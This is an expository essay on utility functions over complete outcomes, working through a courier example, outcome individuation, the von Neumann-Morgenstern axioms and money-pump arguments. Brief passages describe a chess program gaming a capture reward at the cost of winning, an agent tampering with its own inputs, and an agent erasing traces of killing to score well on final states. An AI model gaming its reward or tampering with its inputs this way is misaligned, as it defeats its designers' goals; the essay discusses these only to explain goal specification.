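# Utility functions over complete outcomes in decision theory and reinforcement learning

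## What it means to score a complete outcome

In decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices, a utility function gives each possible outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. These outcomes are complete, meaning that each covers everything that happens in one run of events, from start to finish, in enough detail to determine how good the run was for the agent. An agent that is unsure which outcome its choice will bring about can weight each outcome's number by its probability and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

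Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, usually sets goals through rewards instead. A reward is a number the program receives at every step, and the program learns to make the sum of these numbers large. The two approaches overlap a good deal, and people who move between the fields sometimes use "utility", "reward" and "value" interchangeably. The three differ, however, and the choice between them affects which goals an agent can have and how much work it takes to pursue them.

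### Agents, histories and policies

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program, and its environment is everything else. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, draw the line by control: whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's own motors usually fall outside the agent. The two take turns. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent acts again. A history is the sequence of these actions (a) and observations (o):

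h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₙ oₙ

Whether a history starts with an action or an observation is a matter of convention, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts with an observation. A history can be unfinished. In the simplest setting, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) adopts, every interaction lasts exactly n actions and observations, and only histories of that length are complete.

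A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, after every finite history. It covers histories that may never come about, since the agent needs an answer ready for whatever it observes. Sutton and Barto let the policy depend on a "state" instead, a summary of the past that retains everything relevant to the future. Letting it depend on the whole history is more general, because it does not assume that anyone has found such a summary. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this general form: the policy π takes a history to a distribution over actions, and the environment e takes a history and an action to a distribution over what the agent observes next. (The paper writes ν for the environment.) Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of the whole:

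P(h | π) = π(a₁) · e(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · e(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

In a given environment, each policy determines a lottery, which is a probability distribution over complete outcomes. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing one of these lotteries.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function U gives each complete outcome one real number, and in this setting the complete outcome is a full-length history. (Some definitions are wider. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives every finite history a utility between 0 and 1, so that unfinished runs have scores too.) To get the expected utility of a policy, multiply the utility of each history by its probability and add up the products:

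EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the same formula for lotteries of any kind. The justification for caring about this average rather than, say, the worst case has to come from the axioms of preference. The calculations below assume the rule.

An outcome's utility need not be an amount of pleasure. An agent can assign high utility to an outcome that it will never see or enjoy, and a program with no feelings can have a utility function. Many people did interpret utility as pleasure until the early twentieth century, as Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Philosophers still disagree about whether utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient record of preferences.

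### A courier with three deliveries

Suppose a courier makes three deliveries in a day, and each is either on time or late. That gives eight possible histories. A full history would also include the courier's actions, such as which road to take, but this example omits them because none of the scores below depends on them.

The courier can choose between two policies. Under policy X, the courier takes back roads, and each of the three deliveries is on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Under policy Y, the courier takes a single motorway that is either clear all day or jammed all day, so all three deliveries are on time with probability 0.7 and all three are late otherwise.

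We can score the day in more than one way. U1 counts the on-time deliveries, which would suit a courier who earns a fee for each. U2 is 1 if all three deliveries are on time and 0 otherwise, perhaps because the parcels hold three parts of a machine that the customer needs by evening. U3 is 1 if the last delivery is on time and 0 otherwise.

| History | U1 | U2 | U3 | Chance under X | Chance under Y |
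|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on time, on time, on time | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.7 |
| on time, on time, late | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0 |
| on time, late, on time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.128 | 0 |
| late, on time, on time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.128 | 0 |
| on time, late, late | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |
| late, on time, late | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |
| late, late, on time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.032 | 0 |
| late, late, late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

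From the table, the expected utility under U1 is 3 × 0.512 + 2 × 0.384 + 1 × 0.096 = 2.4 for policy X and 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 for policy Y. Under U3, it is 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y. A courier who maximises either expected utility takes the back roads. Under U2, only the top row counts, so X gives 0.512 and Y gives 0.7, and the courier takes the motorway.

The three cases have the same roads, probabilities and rule of choice, and differ only in the utility function. U2 is the only one that depends on how the deliveries turn out together. Each delivery is more reliable on the back roads, so the back roads score higher under U1 and U3. But the deliveries there succeed independently, each with probability 0.8, so the chance that all three succeed is only 0.512. On the motorway, all three succeed if the day is clear. Y therefore stays ahead under U2 as long as the chance of a clear day is above 0.512,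 and the motorway could get quite a lot worse before a U2 courier switched to the back roads. Under U1 or U3, that chance would have to rise above 0.8 for Y to be the better choice.

The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Raising U1's score for a perfect day from 3 to 10 leaves the ranking of the eight histories unchanged, but X now averages 5.984 and Y averages 7, so the courier switches to the motorway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a pair of abstract lotteries to show that if the numbers represent only a ranking, a change that preserves the ranking can reverse the order of the averages. A utility function meant to guide choices between lotteries must therefore also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

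### Rewards, returns and discounting

A reward function gives a number at each step. In Sutton and Barto's account the reward r is a signal that comes from the environment along with the next state. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats it instead as a function of the history so far, the latest action and the latest observation, so that the agent can work it out from its own experience. Much of reinforcement learning uses something narrower, a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In all these versions a single reward scores a single step, and judging the run takes a further operation, which is to add the rewards up. The sum is the return:

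G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Each reward in the sum is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward one step later counts for 90% as much and a reward two steps later for 81%. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 nothing is discounted, which is harmless when the run is short but can make the sum infinite when the run never ends.

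Give the courier a reward of 1 for each on-time delivery and 0 for each late one. Without discounting, the return is exactly U1. With γ = 0.9 it is something else. A day that goes on time, on time, late now has a return of 1.9, and a day that goes late, on time, on time has 1.71, although U1 gives both of them 2. People often think of the discount factor as a technical setting, but here it has changed which days the courier prefers. (It does not change the choice of road in this case, where X still wins by 2.168 to 1.897.)

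The return is one number for the whole run, so every return is also a utility function over histories. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from this observation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and replace the sum of rewards in AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected discounted rewards, with a more general utility function on histories. Finding rewards that reproduce a given utility function is harder, and whether it can be done for U2 depends on how much of the earlier history each reward may take into account.

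Games such as chess are an intermediate case. Sutton and Barto give a chess program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. Formally, the program receives a reward after each move, but only the final reward can be nonzero, and it scores the result of the game. Sutton and Barto warn against adding rewards for capturing pieces, since the program might then find a way to capture pieces at the cost of losing. It would be maximising a sum in which the result, which is what the designer cares about, is only one term.

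### Value as a forecast

A value function gives the expected utility, or the expected return, of following a policy from a given point on. For utilities, with h the history so far and H the complete history that will eventually result:

V(h) = E[ U(H) | h, π ]

A courier who cares about U2 and has chosen the back roads starts the morning with a value of 0.512. The value rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after one on-time delivery, to 0.8 after two, and to 1 after three. One late delivery at any point takes it to 0 for the rest of the day. On the motorway the value starts at 0.7 and jumps to 1 or 0 after the first delivery, which reveals the state of the road. The value changes while U2 stays the same because the value is a forecast of U2, which depends on the policy and the environment as well as on the function. Bowling and colleagues make a similar separation when they define a goal by which histories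 are desirable, with no mention of the environment, and leave the environment to determine which histories are possible.

In reinforcement learning, the value normally counts only future rewards. For a courier on the back roads who has already made one on-time delivery, the undiscounted value is 1.6, while the expected U1 of the whole day is 2.6. The difference is the 1 already earned, which stays the same whatever the courier does next, so the same action is best under both conventions.

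A large reward does not guarantee a large value, or vice versa. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid of 25 squares, on which an agent moves at random and loses a point for bumping into the edge. They set γ = 0.9. One square gives a reward of 10 but then moves the agent near the edge, where bumps are likely, so its value is only 8.8. Another gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a better spot, so its value is 5.3.

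Values also differ from utilities and rewards in that an agent has to estimate them and can get them wrong. If the courier wrongly thinks the motorway is clear nine days in ten, more experience should correct the forecast. But if the courier was given U2 when U1 was intended, the error was made by whoever chose the goal, and no amount of driving will reveal it.

### Scoring before or after averaging

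Another mistake is to average the outcomes before applying the utility function. If 1 stands for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, U2 is the product of the three entries. The average outcome is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) under X and (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) under Y. Applying U2 to these averages gives 0.512 for X and 0.343 for Y, so X ranks higher. Expected utility requires applying U2 to each complete day and then averaging, which gives 0.512 for X and 0.7 for Y, so Y ranks higher. The average outcome does not show that the deliveries succeed or fail together under Y, which is the only reason for a U2 courier to take the motorway.

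*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in problems with several reward signals. A designer can score each step, each whole run, or the average over runs. If the score is a plain weighted sum, as U1 is, all three lead to the same best policy; otherwise the best policies can differ. A firm that processes thousands of videos a day may reasonably care about its average power use and speed, while a patient who has a treatment once cares how that treatment turns out. The paper's worked example is a month's schedule for three workers who handle toxic substances. A high dose can do harm within a day, a high total over the month, and a high average over a longer period, and the three ways of scoring lead to different schedules.

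Mertens and colleagues conclude that the field needs methods for handling all these timescales together. A utility function over complete outcomes already partly meets this need, since the daily doses and the monthly total are both facts about one month's run, and a single function can penalise both. The long-run average depends on many months, so to score it in the same way, the designer would have to treat all those months as one run, and the number of possible histories would grow enormously.

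### Questions the courier leaves open

The courier example leaves open how much detail an outcome must include before one number can score it. If it matters whether the courier ran a red light, eight histories are too few. The example also doesn't show where a function like U2 comes from, which preferences between lotteries guarantee that one exists, or whether having one rules out any behaviour. Other questions are whether step-by-step rewards can express the same goals, how much memory they need, and how much harder planning is when the score depends on the entire day. The function must also score rounds that never end or stop halfway. If a parcel arrives late but the courier's screen shows it as on time, whoever defines the function must decide which counts. For goals more complicated than delivering three parcels, specifying which outcomes are good and which would be disastrous may take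 a great deal of information.

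## What counts as a complete outcome

The courier's table of eight histories doesn't distinguish histories by red lights, so it is too coarse for a courier who cares about them. We therefore have to decide what counts as an outcome before we score any. The usual candidates are the state of the world when the run ends, the agent's own history, and the history of the whole world.

### Final states, histories and world histories

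A utility function over final states has the form U(s), where s describes how things stand at the end. It suits goals for which only the result counts. Chess nearly fits, since checkmate is visible on the board, but a player can also claim a draw when the same position has come up three times, and the last position alone doesn't show whether it has. No function of the final state can reproduce the courier's U1, U2 or U3 if late parcels still arrive by evening, because all eight histories then end with the same parcels in the same houses.

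Final states also leave out how the world came to be that way. Suppose that the people in world A live decent lives, that world B would contain different and happier people, and that U(A) = 6 and U(B) = 10. An agent in world A could bring about B by killing everyone and replacing them. Because that plan ends in B, it scores 10, while leaving people alone scores 6. Lowering U(B) below 6 would prevent the killing, but the agent would then also choose A over B when neither requires anyone to die, such as when deciding who will settle an empty planet. A function of the whole course of events avoids the problem because it can give 10 to a world that is B throughout, 6 to one that is A throughout, and −100 to one in which B replaces A by murder.

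Even if the score depended on traces of the killing in the final state, such as graves, records and memories, an agent that killed everyone and then destroyed those traces would get the full 10. A final state with an indelible record of everything that ever happened would close this gap, but scoring such a state amounts to scoring the whole history.

The agent's history, its sequence of actions and observations, keeps the order of events but leaves out whatever the agent never observes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why this matters with an example. A person near the end of life chooses between gambles that will be settled after their death, with the winnings going to their children. The person's history is the same whether the chosen gamble turns out well or badly, but they still care about the result.

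A world history covers everything that happens in the world, including what the agent never observes. Since the agent is part of the world, each world history w contains exactly one history of the agent, h(w), and many world histories can contain the same one. Any utility function U over the agent's histories therefore defines one over world histories, U(h(w)). Utility functions over final states can be extended to world histories in the same way. Some utility functions over world histories can't be reduced to either kind, so world histories can express the most goals. Using this wider domain affects what the agent aims at, especially if the agent can tamper with its own inputs, but it gives the agent no new policies because the agent can still act only on its own observations.

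### Small worlds and grand worlds

A full world history would specify the position of every particle at every moment, which nobody can write down. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book laid out much of modern decision theory, used a simpler model. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* describes its parts as states of the world, consequences, and acts, which are functions from states to consequences. A grand world includes everything. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* explains that in what Savage called a small world, the agent has the whole table of states, acts and consequences available.

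The consequences in a small world are rarely complete outcomes. *Risk writ large* recalls Savage's point that every decision has countless possible outcomes. Someone who takes a safe million dollars may still face illness or family trouble that outweighs the money. "Getting a million dollars" is therefore a lottery over grand-world outcomes, and its utility is an average of their utilities.

A single number can stand for that average only if the average is the same whichever act led to the consequence. Suppose a U2 courier assigns a utility of 1 to a perfect day without running a red light and 0.5 to one that involved running a red light. If 40% of perfect days on the back roads involve a red light and none on the motorway do, a perfect day has an average utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on the back roads and 1 on the motorway. No single score for the top row of the table is right for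 both policies, so the courier has to split the row in two.

Savage did not think that people could keep splitting rows until they reached the grand world. *Making decisions in large worlds* quotes two proverbs he used to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, although many of his successors apply it everywhere. His warning is about what agents can work out in advance, so it doesn't count against defining an agent's preferences over world histories.

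### Outcomes that settle what the agent cares about

Most of the detail in a world history makes no difference to anyone, so an outcome can be much coarser and still be complete. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls such an outcome a concern: a proposition, or set of possible worlds, that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. A proposition meets this standard if the agent would be equally satisfied however it came true.

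Someone whose only basic desire is to be free from pain has two concerns, pain and no pain. If the person also wants to be admired, there are four. The textbook gives them these utilities:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 5 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | −5 |

"Pain" on its own no longer passes the test, since it can turn out to be worth 1 or −5. If p is the person's probability of being admired given pain, its utility is

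U(pain) = 1 · p + (−5) · (1 − p) = 6p − 5

This is 0.4 if p is 0.9 and −4.4 if p is 0.1, so a change of belief can turn pain from slightly good to very bad. The four numbers in the table don't depend on what the person believes, so a utility function over complete outcomes can represent the agent's goals separately from its beliefs.

By this test, how much detail makes an outcome complete depends on the agent. A U1 courier needs four outcomes, one for each possible number of on-time deliveries. A U2 courier needs only "all on time" and "not all on time", and a U3 courier needs only whether the last parcel was on time. The eight-row table was more detailed than any of them needed. The number of outcomes can still grow quickly when an agent has many concerns. The textbook chapter *Separability* points out that ten independent yes-or-no matters give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

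### The mother's coin toss

People also care about how things come about. A well-known example goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, and Mark Machina gave it its familiar form in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a fair coin than give the treat directly to either child.

Let a be the utility of Abbie getting the treat and b the utility of Ben getting it. The coin toss then has expected utility (a + b)/2. If the mother prefers the toss to giving the treat to Abbie, (a + b)/2 must be greater than a, so b is greater than a. If she also prefers the toss to giving it to Ben, a must be greater than b. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Yet preferring the toss because it is fair doesn't seem irrational.

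The conflict disappears if the outcome includes the procedure. Suppose the mother assigns utility 0.5 to Abbie getting the treat by her mother's decision, 0.6 to Ben getting it that way, 0.9 to Abbie getting it by a fair toss and 1 to Ben getting it by a fair toss. The toss now has expected utility 0.95, which is higher than the 0.5 or 0.6 she would get by choosing a child herself. The toss is part of the mother's history but not of the final state, in which a child has a treat. The history also explains why she stops after one toss. If only the recipient mattered, then after heads she would again prefer a toss to giving Abbie the treat, and she would never hand it over. Because the history includes the first toss, Abbie has already won fairly and another toss would gain nothing.

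Including the procedure in the outcome creates a problem for measuring utilities. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, relies on the agent's preferences between outcomes and lotteries over other outcomes. For this mother, one such lottery is between "Abbie gets the treat and chance plays no part" and "Ben gets the treat and chance plays no part". That lottery is impossible, since chance plays a part in any lottery. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as a real drawback, because it undermines both a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising its expected value.

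### How finely to divide outcomes

If the mother may include the toss in the outcome, it isn't obvious what an agent must leave out. The philosopher John Broome discusses Maurice, who would choose Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. But we can split "staying at home" into "staying at home when Rome was on offer" and "staying at home when mountaineering was on offer". Maurice can then rank the first of these above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second, without a circle. The same move would remove any circle, and Broome worries that requirements like transitivity would then be vacuous. Filipović takes up this worry in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation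 of the Outcomes*.

Decision theorists had made similar complaints decades earlier. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes Howard Raiffa's 1968 remark that after such redescriptions "no longer is zero the same as zero". It also quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that if theorists may interpret consequences however they like, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

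Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother's outcomes count as different because fairness is a good reason to prefer one way of allocating the treat. Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different only if it's rational to care which trip he turned down. Perhaps it is rational, if staying at home to avoid the mountains is cowardly and staying at home to avoid Rome is not. Otherwise the two count as one outcome, and his preferences are irrational.

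James Dreier objected that a good reason can't justify the choices of an agent who doesn't have it. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when offered only the smaller two. Politeness would explain this, since the guest takes the second-largest slice each time. But if the guest has never thought about politeness, the choices may be inconsistent. Dreier's objection favours dividing outcomes according to the agent's actual preferences. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this rule to the others, but add that it is hard to apply. We can ask the guest about politeness, but people facing complicated gambles may not understand a theorist's list of outcomes, let alone divide outcomes the same way.

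Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, raises a different objection to Broome's rule. Someone might prefer x to y although rationality requires indifference, and pay to get x. Under Broome's rule the utility function cannot distinguish x from y, so paying for x violates expected utility theory. But paying serves the person's desire, so if anything is irrational, it is the desire itself. Schwarz therefore rejects any substantive limit on what can distinguish two outcomes, and accepts that the theory then rules out no behaviour by itself. It makes predictions once we add assumptions about what people want and believe, for which we often have good evidence. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess championship want to win.

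*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a similar division of labour. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures what is relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate.

I think much of the dispute changes if outcomes are world histories from the start. Maurice's two ways of staying at home are then already different outcomes, so nobody has to split an outcome after seeing an awkward choice. It is still an open question whether the two may have different scores, so Broome's rule becomes a limit on the utility function. Critics can still call the theory empty, but their objection is now about how freely a theorist may choose the scores.

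Baccelli and Mongin also object that theorists often redescribe only the outcomes that cause trouble, and this change doesn't answer that objection. One of their examples comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A person can take 100 million francs for certain or draw one of 100 balls, of which ten pay 500 million, 89 pay 100 million and one pays nothing. To explain why people take the certain 100 million, some theorists add regret to the outcome of drawing the losing ball. But a person who took the sure money could also regret it on learning that one of the ten best balls had come up. Whether the explanation works depends on how the two regrets compare, and a theorist who includes only one hasn't yet described complete outcomes.

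### Choosing between whole lives

Critics also complain that complete outcomes have little to do with real decisions. Outside thought experiments, nobody chooses between two options that each specify the rest of a life in full. Most people could say which of two such lives they preferred only by working it out from their feelings about particular events.

The usual reply is that every choice can be modelled as a choice between lotteries over world histories. Ordering tea rather than coffee slightly changes the probabilities of a vast number of histories. The agent need not care about most of the differences between them. A person who wants $100 does not care what some distant galaxy was doing five billion years ago, so we can group together histories that differ only in that. Nobody has exact probabilities for such details, but people lack them for much coarser outcomes too.

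Feelings about a particular event can depend on the rest of a life. *Separability* describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Whether this person wants wine tonight depends on the evenings before and after, so a fixed score for "a glass of wine" can't capture the preference. The preference is about a stretch of history, but the person can have it without imagining an entire life.

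A stronger version of the complaint is that preferences over whole histories can never be inconsistent, since an agent might like a strange sequence of events. For example, someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays might pay a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. This person gets the preferred shirt each day and has no reason to complain. But suppose that, for next Monday alone, the person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. Starting with a ticket for a red shirt, the person trades it for a yellow ticket, then for a green one, and then pays a dollar to get the red one back. The person now has the original ticket and one dollar less, which they consider worse than never having traded. The argument assumes only that the person cares about shirts and money and not about the trading itself, since someone who enjoys trading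 in circles may find it worth the dollar.

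## From preferences between gambles to a utility function, axiom by axiom

The person with the shirt tickets has no utility function for next Monday. Yellow would need a higher number than red, green a higher number than yellow, and red a higher number than green, which is impossible. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences do have a utility function. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, and it takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. (Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built theories that derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well.)

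Bowling and colleagues state the theorem for lotteries over histories. Write A ≿ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
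- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on histories whose expected value ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to turn this utility function into step-by-step rewards.

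### Building the function by hand

Suppose a courier cares only about how many of the three parcels arrive on time, but has never assigned utilities to the possible days. We give a day with all three on time a utility of 1 and a day with all three late a utility of 0. To find the utility of a day with two on time, we offer the courier a choice between that day for certain and a gamble that gives all three on time with probability p and all three late otherwise. The courier takes the gamble when p is 1 and the certain day when p is 0. By continuity, the courier is indifferent at some p in between, and that p is the day's utility. Say it is 0.5 for two parcels on time and 0.2 for one.

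These turn out to be the right numbers to average. On the back roads, the courier has a 0.512 chance of a perfect day, 0.384 of two parcels on time, 0.096 of one and 0.008 of none. Independence lets us replace each middling day with the gamble that the courier finds exactly as good, without making the whole lottery better or worse. Only perfect days and ruined days are then left, and the chance of a perfect day is

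0.512 + 0.384 × 0.5 + 0.096 × 0.2 = 0.7232

The motorway gives a perfect day with probability 0.7 and a ruined one otherwise. The back roads have an expected utility of 0.7232, which on this scale means that the courier likes them just as much as a gamble with a 0.7232 chance of a perfect day and a ruined one otherwise. The courier prefers a larger chance of a perfect day to a smaller one, so by transitivity the courier prefers the back roads to the motorway.

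The argument also assumes that the courier treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equivalent to the single lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, Reduction, while Bowling and colleagues build it into their notation. Someone who prefers two draws to one because they enjoy the suspense would violate it.

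### What the numbers mean

The courier could have used a different scale. Setting the worst day at 3 and the best at 13 puts the middling days at 5 and 8. The back roads then average 10.232 and the motorway 10, so the courier still chooses the back roads. Two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when U′ = aU + b for some positive a. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, compares this to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Squaring the courier's numbers keeps the order of the days but is not a change of this form, and it sends the courier to the motorway, as the earlier change from 3 to 10 did.

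It therefore makes no sense to call a perfect day twice as good as a day with two parcels on time. On the first scale 1 is twice 0.5, but on the second 13 is not twice 8. Comparisons between gaps stay the same when the scale changes. On both scales, the step from none on time to two is as large as the step from two to three. But this only restates the courier's indifference between two on time for certain and an even gamble on three or none. Nobody can compare this courier's 0.5 with another courier's. The figure also combines how much the courier values the parcels with how the courier feels about gambling, since a more cautious courier would have asked for a higher break-even chance.

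Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the theorem for finite sets of outcomes in Lean 4, a proof assistant. Lean checks by machine that each step follows from the axioms as written, but it cannot check that they are the axioms the author intended, and one of Li's is too strong. Li's continuity axiom also applies when the middle lottery is exactly as good as the best one. If both of these lotteries are a perfect day for certain and the worst is a ruined day, the axiom requires some gamble between the two days to be better than a perfect day for certain. Independence forbids that, so Li's axioms, read literally, hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. The usual version of the continuity axiom avoids the conflict by requiring the middle lottery to be strictly worse than the best and strictly better than the worst.

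### Options the agent cannot rank

The theorem does not settle whether anyone should have such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main challenges to expected utility, and one of them, goods that people cannot measure against each other, is a problem for completeness. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives the example of Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Even with every detail filled in, neither life seems better for her, but they don't seem equally good either. An extra $1,000 of salary improves the artist's life without making it better than the banker's, whereas if the two were equally good, any improvement would make it better. If Patricia's preferences follow the same pattern, she has a preferential gap between the two lives, which completeness rules out.

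Inferring a gap in preferences from the $1,000 case relies on transitivity. Raleigh argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who is already sure that preferences are complete can instead conclude from the same case that they are not transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such arguments do reveal incompleteness, and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

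Gaps in a person's preferences are also easy to miss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data for training AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and are not allowed to answer that the two are incomparable. As a result, a fully rational person can appear to make mistakes.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can use several utility functions, and prefer one lottery to another only if the first has higher expected utility on all of them. (Robert Aumann developed a theory without completeness in 1962.) Suppose a courier cares about U1, the number of parcels on time, and U2, whether all three are on time, but has no rate of exchange between them. If the chance of a clear day is between 0.512 and 0.8, the motorway is better under U2 and worse under U1, so the courier has a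 gap between the two roads. The gap remains if the chance rises from 0.7 to 0.72.

Such an agent can lose money for nothing. Suppose Patricia has the artist's job with the extra $1,000. She may swap it for the banker's job, since she prefers neither to the other, and then swap the banker's job for the artist's job without the $1,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she had at the start.

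The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that nothing forces her to make both swaps. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid artist's job, she stays a banker. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, the policy never requires her to act against a preference and protects her from every money pump of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen has since turned the idea into a formal choice rule, and concludes that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximiser.

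Thornley also argued that writers on AI safety had misdescribed the mathematics. They often appealed to "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that fails to maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms with utility functions and does not involve trades or losses. Other theorems cited as coherence theorems concern only beliefs or assume completeness. Money pumps do involve losses, but they are arguments whose premises an opponent can deny.

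Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains a harder test. Suppose Patricia has job A, and has a gap between A and B that small fees don't close. She knows that she will face these choices:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A for good, or go on.
2. Pay a larger fee and keep A for good, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Keep A for free, or take B and pay a fee.

She would pay nothing if she went on three times and then kept A. But Gustafsson argues that she should not go on to a choice that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. At choice 4 she might keep A or end up with B minus a fee. She should therefore take B at choice 3, since she doesn't prefer either of those outcomes to B and might end up with the worse one. At choice 2 she might pay the larger fee or go on and get B. So at choice 1 she pays the small fee, because if she went on she might pay the larger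 one and, again, could not get anything she prefers.

Thornley's policy also protects her here. Once she has turned down B at choice 3, she won't pay for B at choice 4, so she can safely go on. Gustafsson replies that by then she can no longer get B without the fee, and that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost that shouldn't affect what she does next. Peter Hammond relied on much the same assumption in a 1988 theorem that derives completeness, transitivity and independence from consistent behaviour in branching decisions. In Grilo's summary of the theorem, one premise is that what an agent does at any point doesn't depend on how it got there.

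So the argument for completeness depends on whether an agent may use its past refusals to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. Perhaps an ideally rational agent would ignore them. It is less clear why a capable program would have to, since it needs only a record of what it has turned down and gives up nothing it cares about by following the policy. A better reason for doubt is that refusals accumulate, so an agent that has turned down many options has fewer choices left open and may end up choosing much as an agent with complete preferences would.

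Tarsney and colleagues argue against gaps without appealing to trades. Suppose a fair coin will decide two people's lives. In the mixed lottery, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In the matched lottery, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. The matched lottery is better for each person, because it gives them the same even chance of being a banker and otherwise a better artist's life. Yet each result of the matched lottery is incomparable with each result of the mixed one, so it is puzzling how the matched lottery could be better overall.

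Tarsney and colleagues count this against incomparability, but they think its defenders can naturally respond by denying that a better lottery must have at least one possible outcome that is better than some possible outcome of the other. The preferences of an agent with several utility functions already violate this principle. Suppose one function assigns 1 to an artist's life, 1.1 to the improved version and 0 to a banker's, while another assigns 0, 0.1 and 1. If we add up the two people's scores, the mixed lottery has an expected utility of 1 on both functions and the matched lottery 1.1, so the agent prefers the matched lottery even though its possible outcomes are incomparable with those of the mixed one.

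### Preferences that run in a circle

Violations of transitivity cost more. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. Like the owner of the shirt ticket, the candidate pays to end up back at the start, spending $20 to move from the full professorship to the assistant post, $20 to move to the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship.

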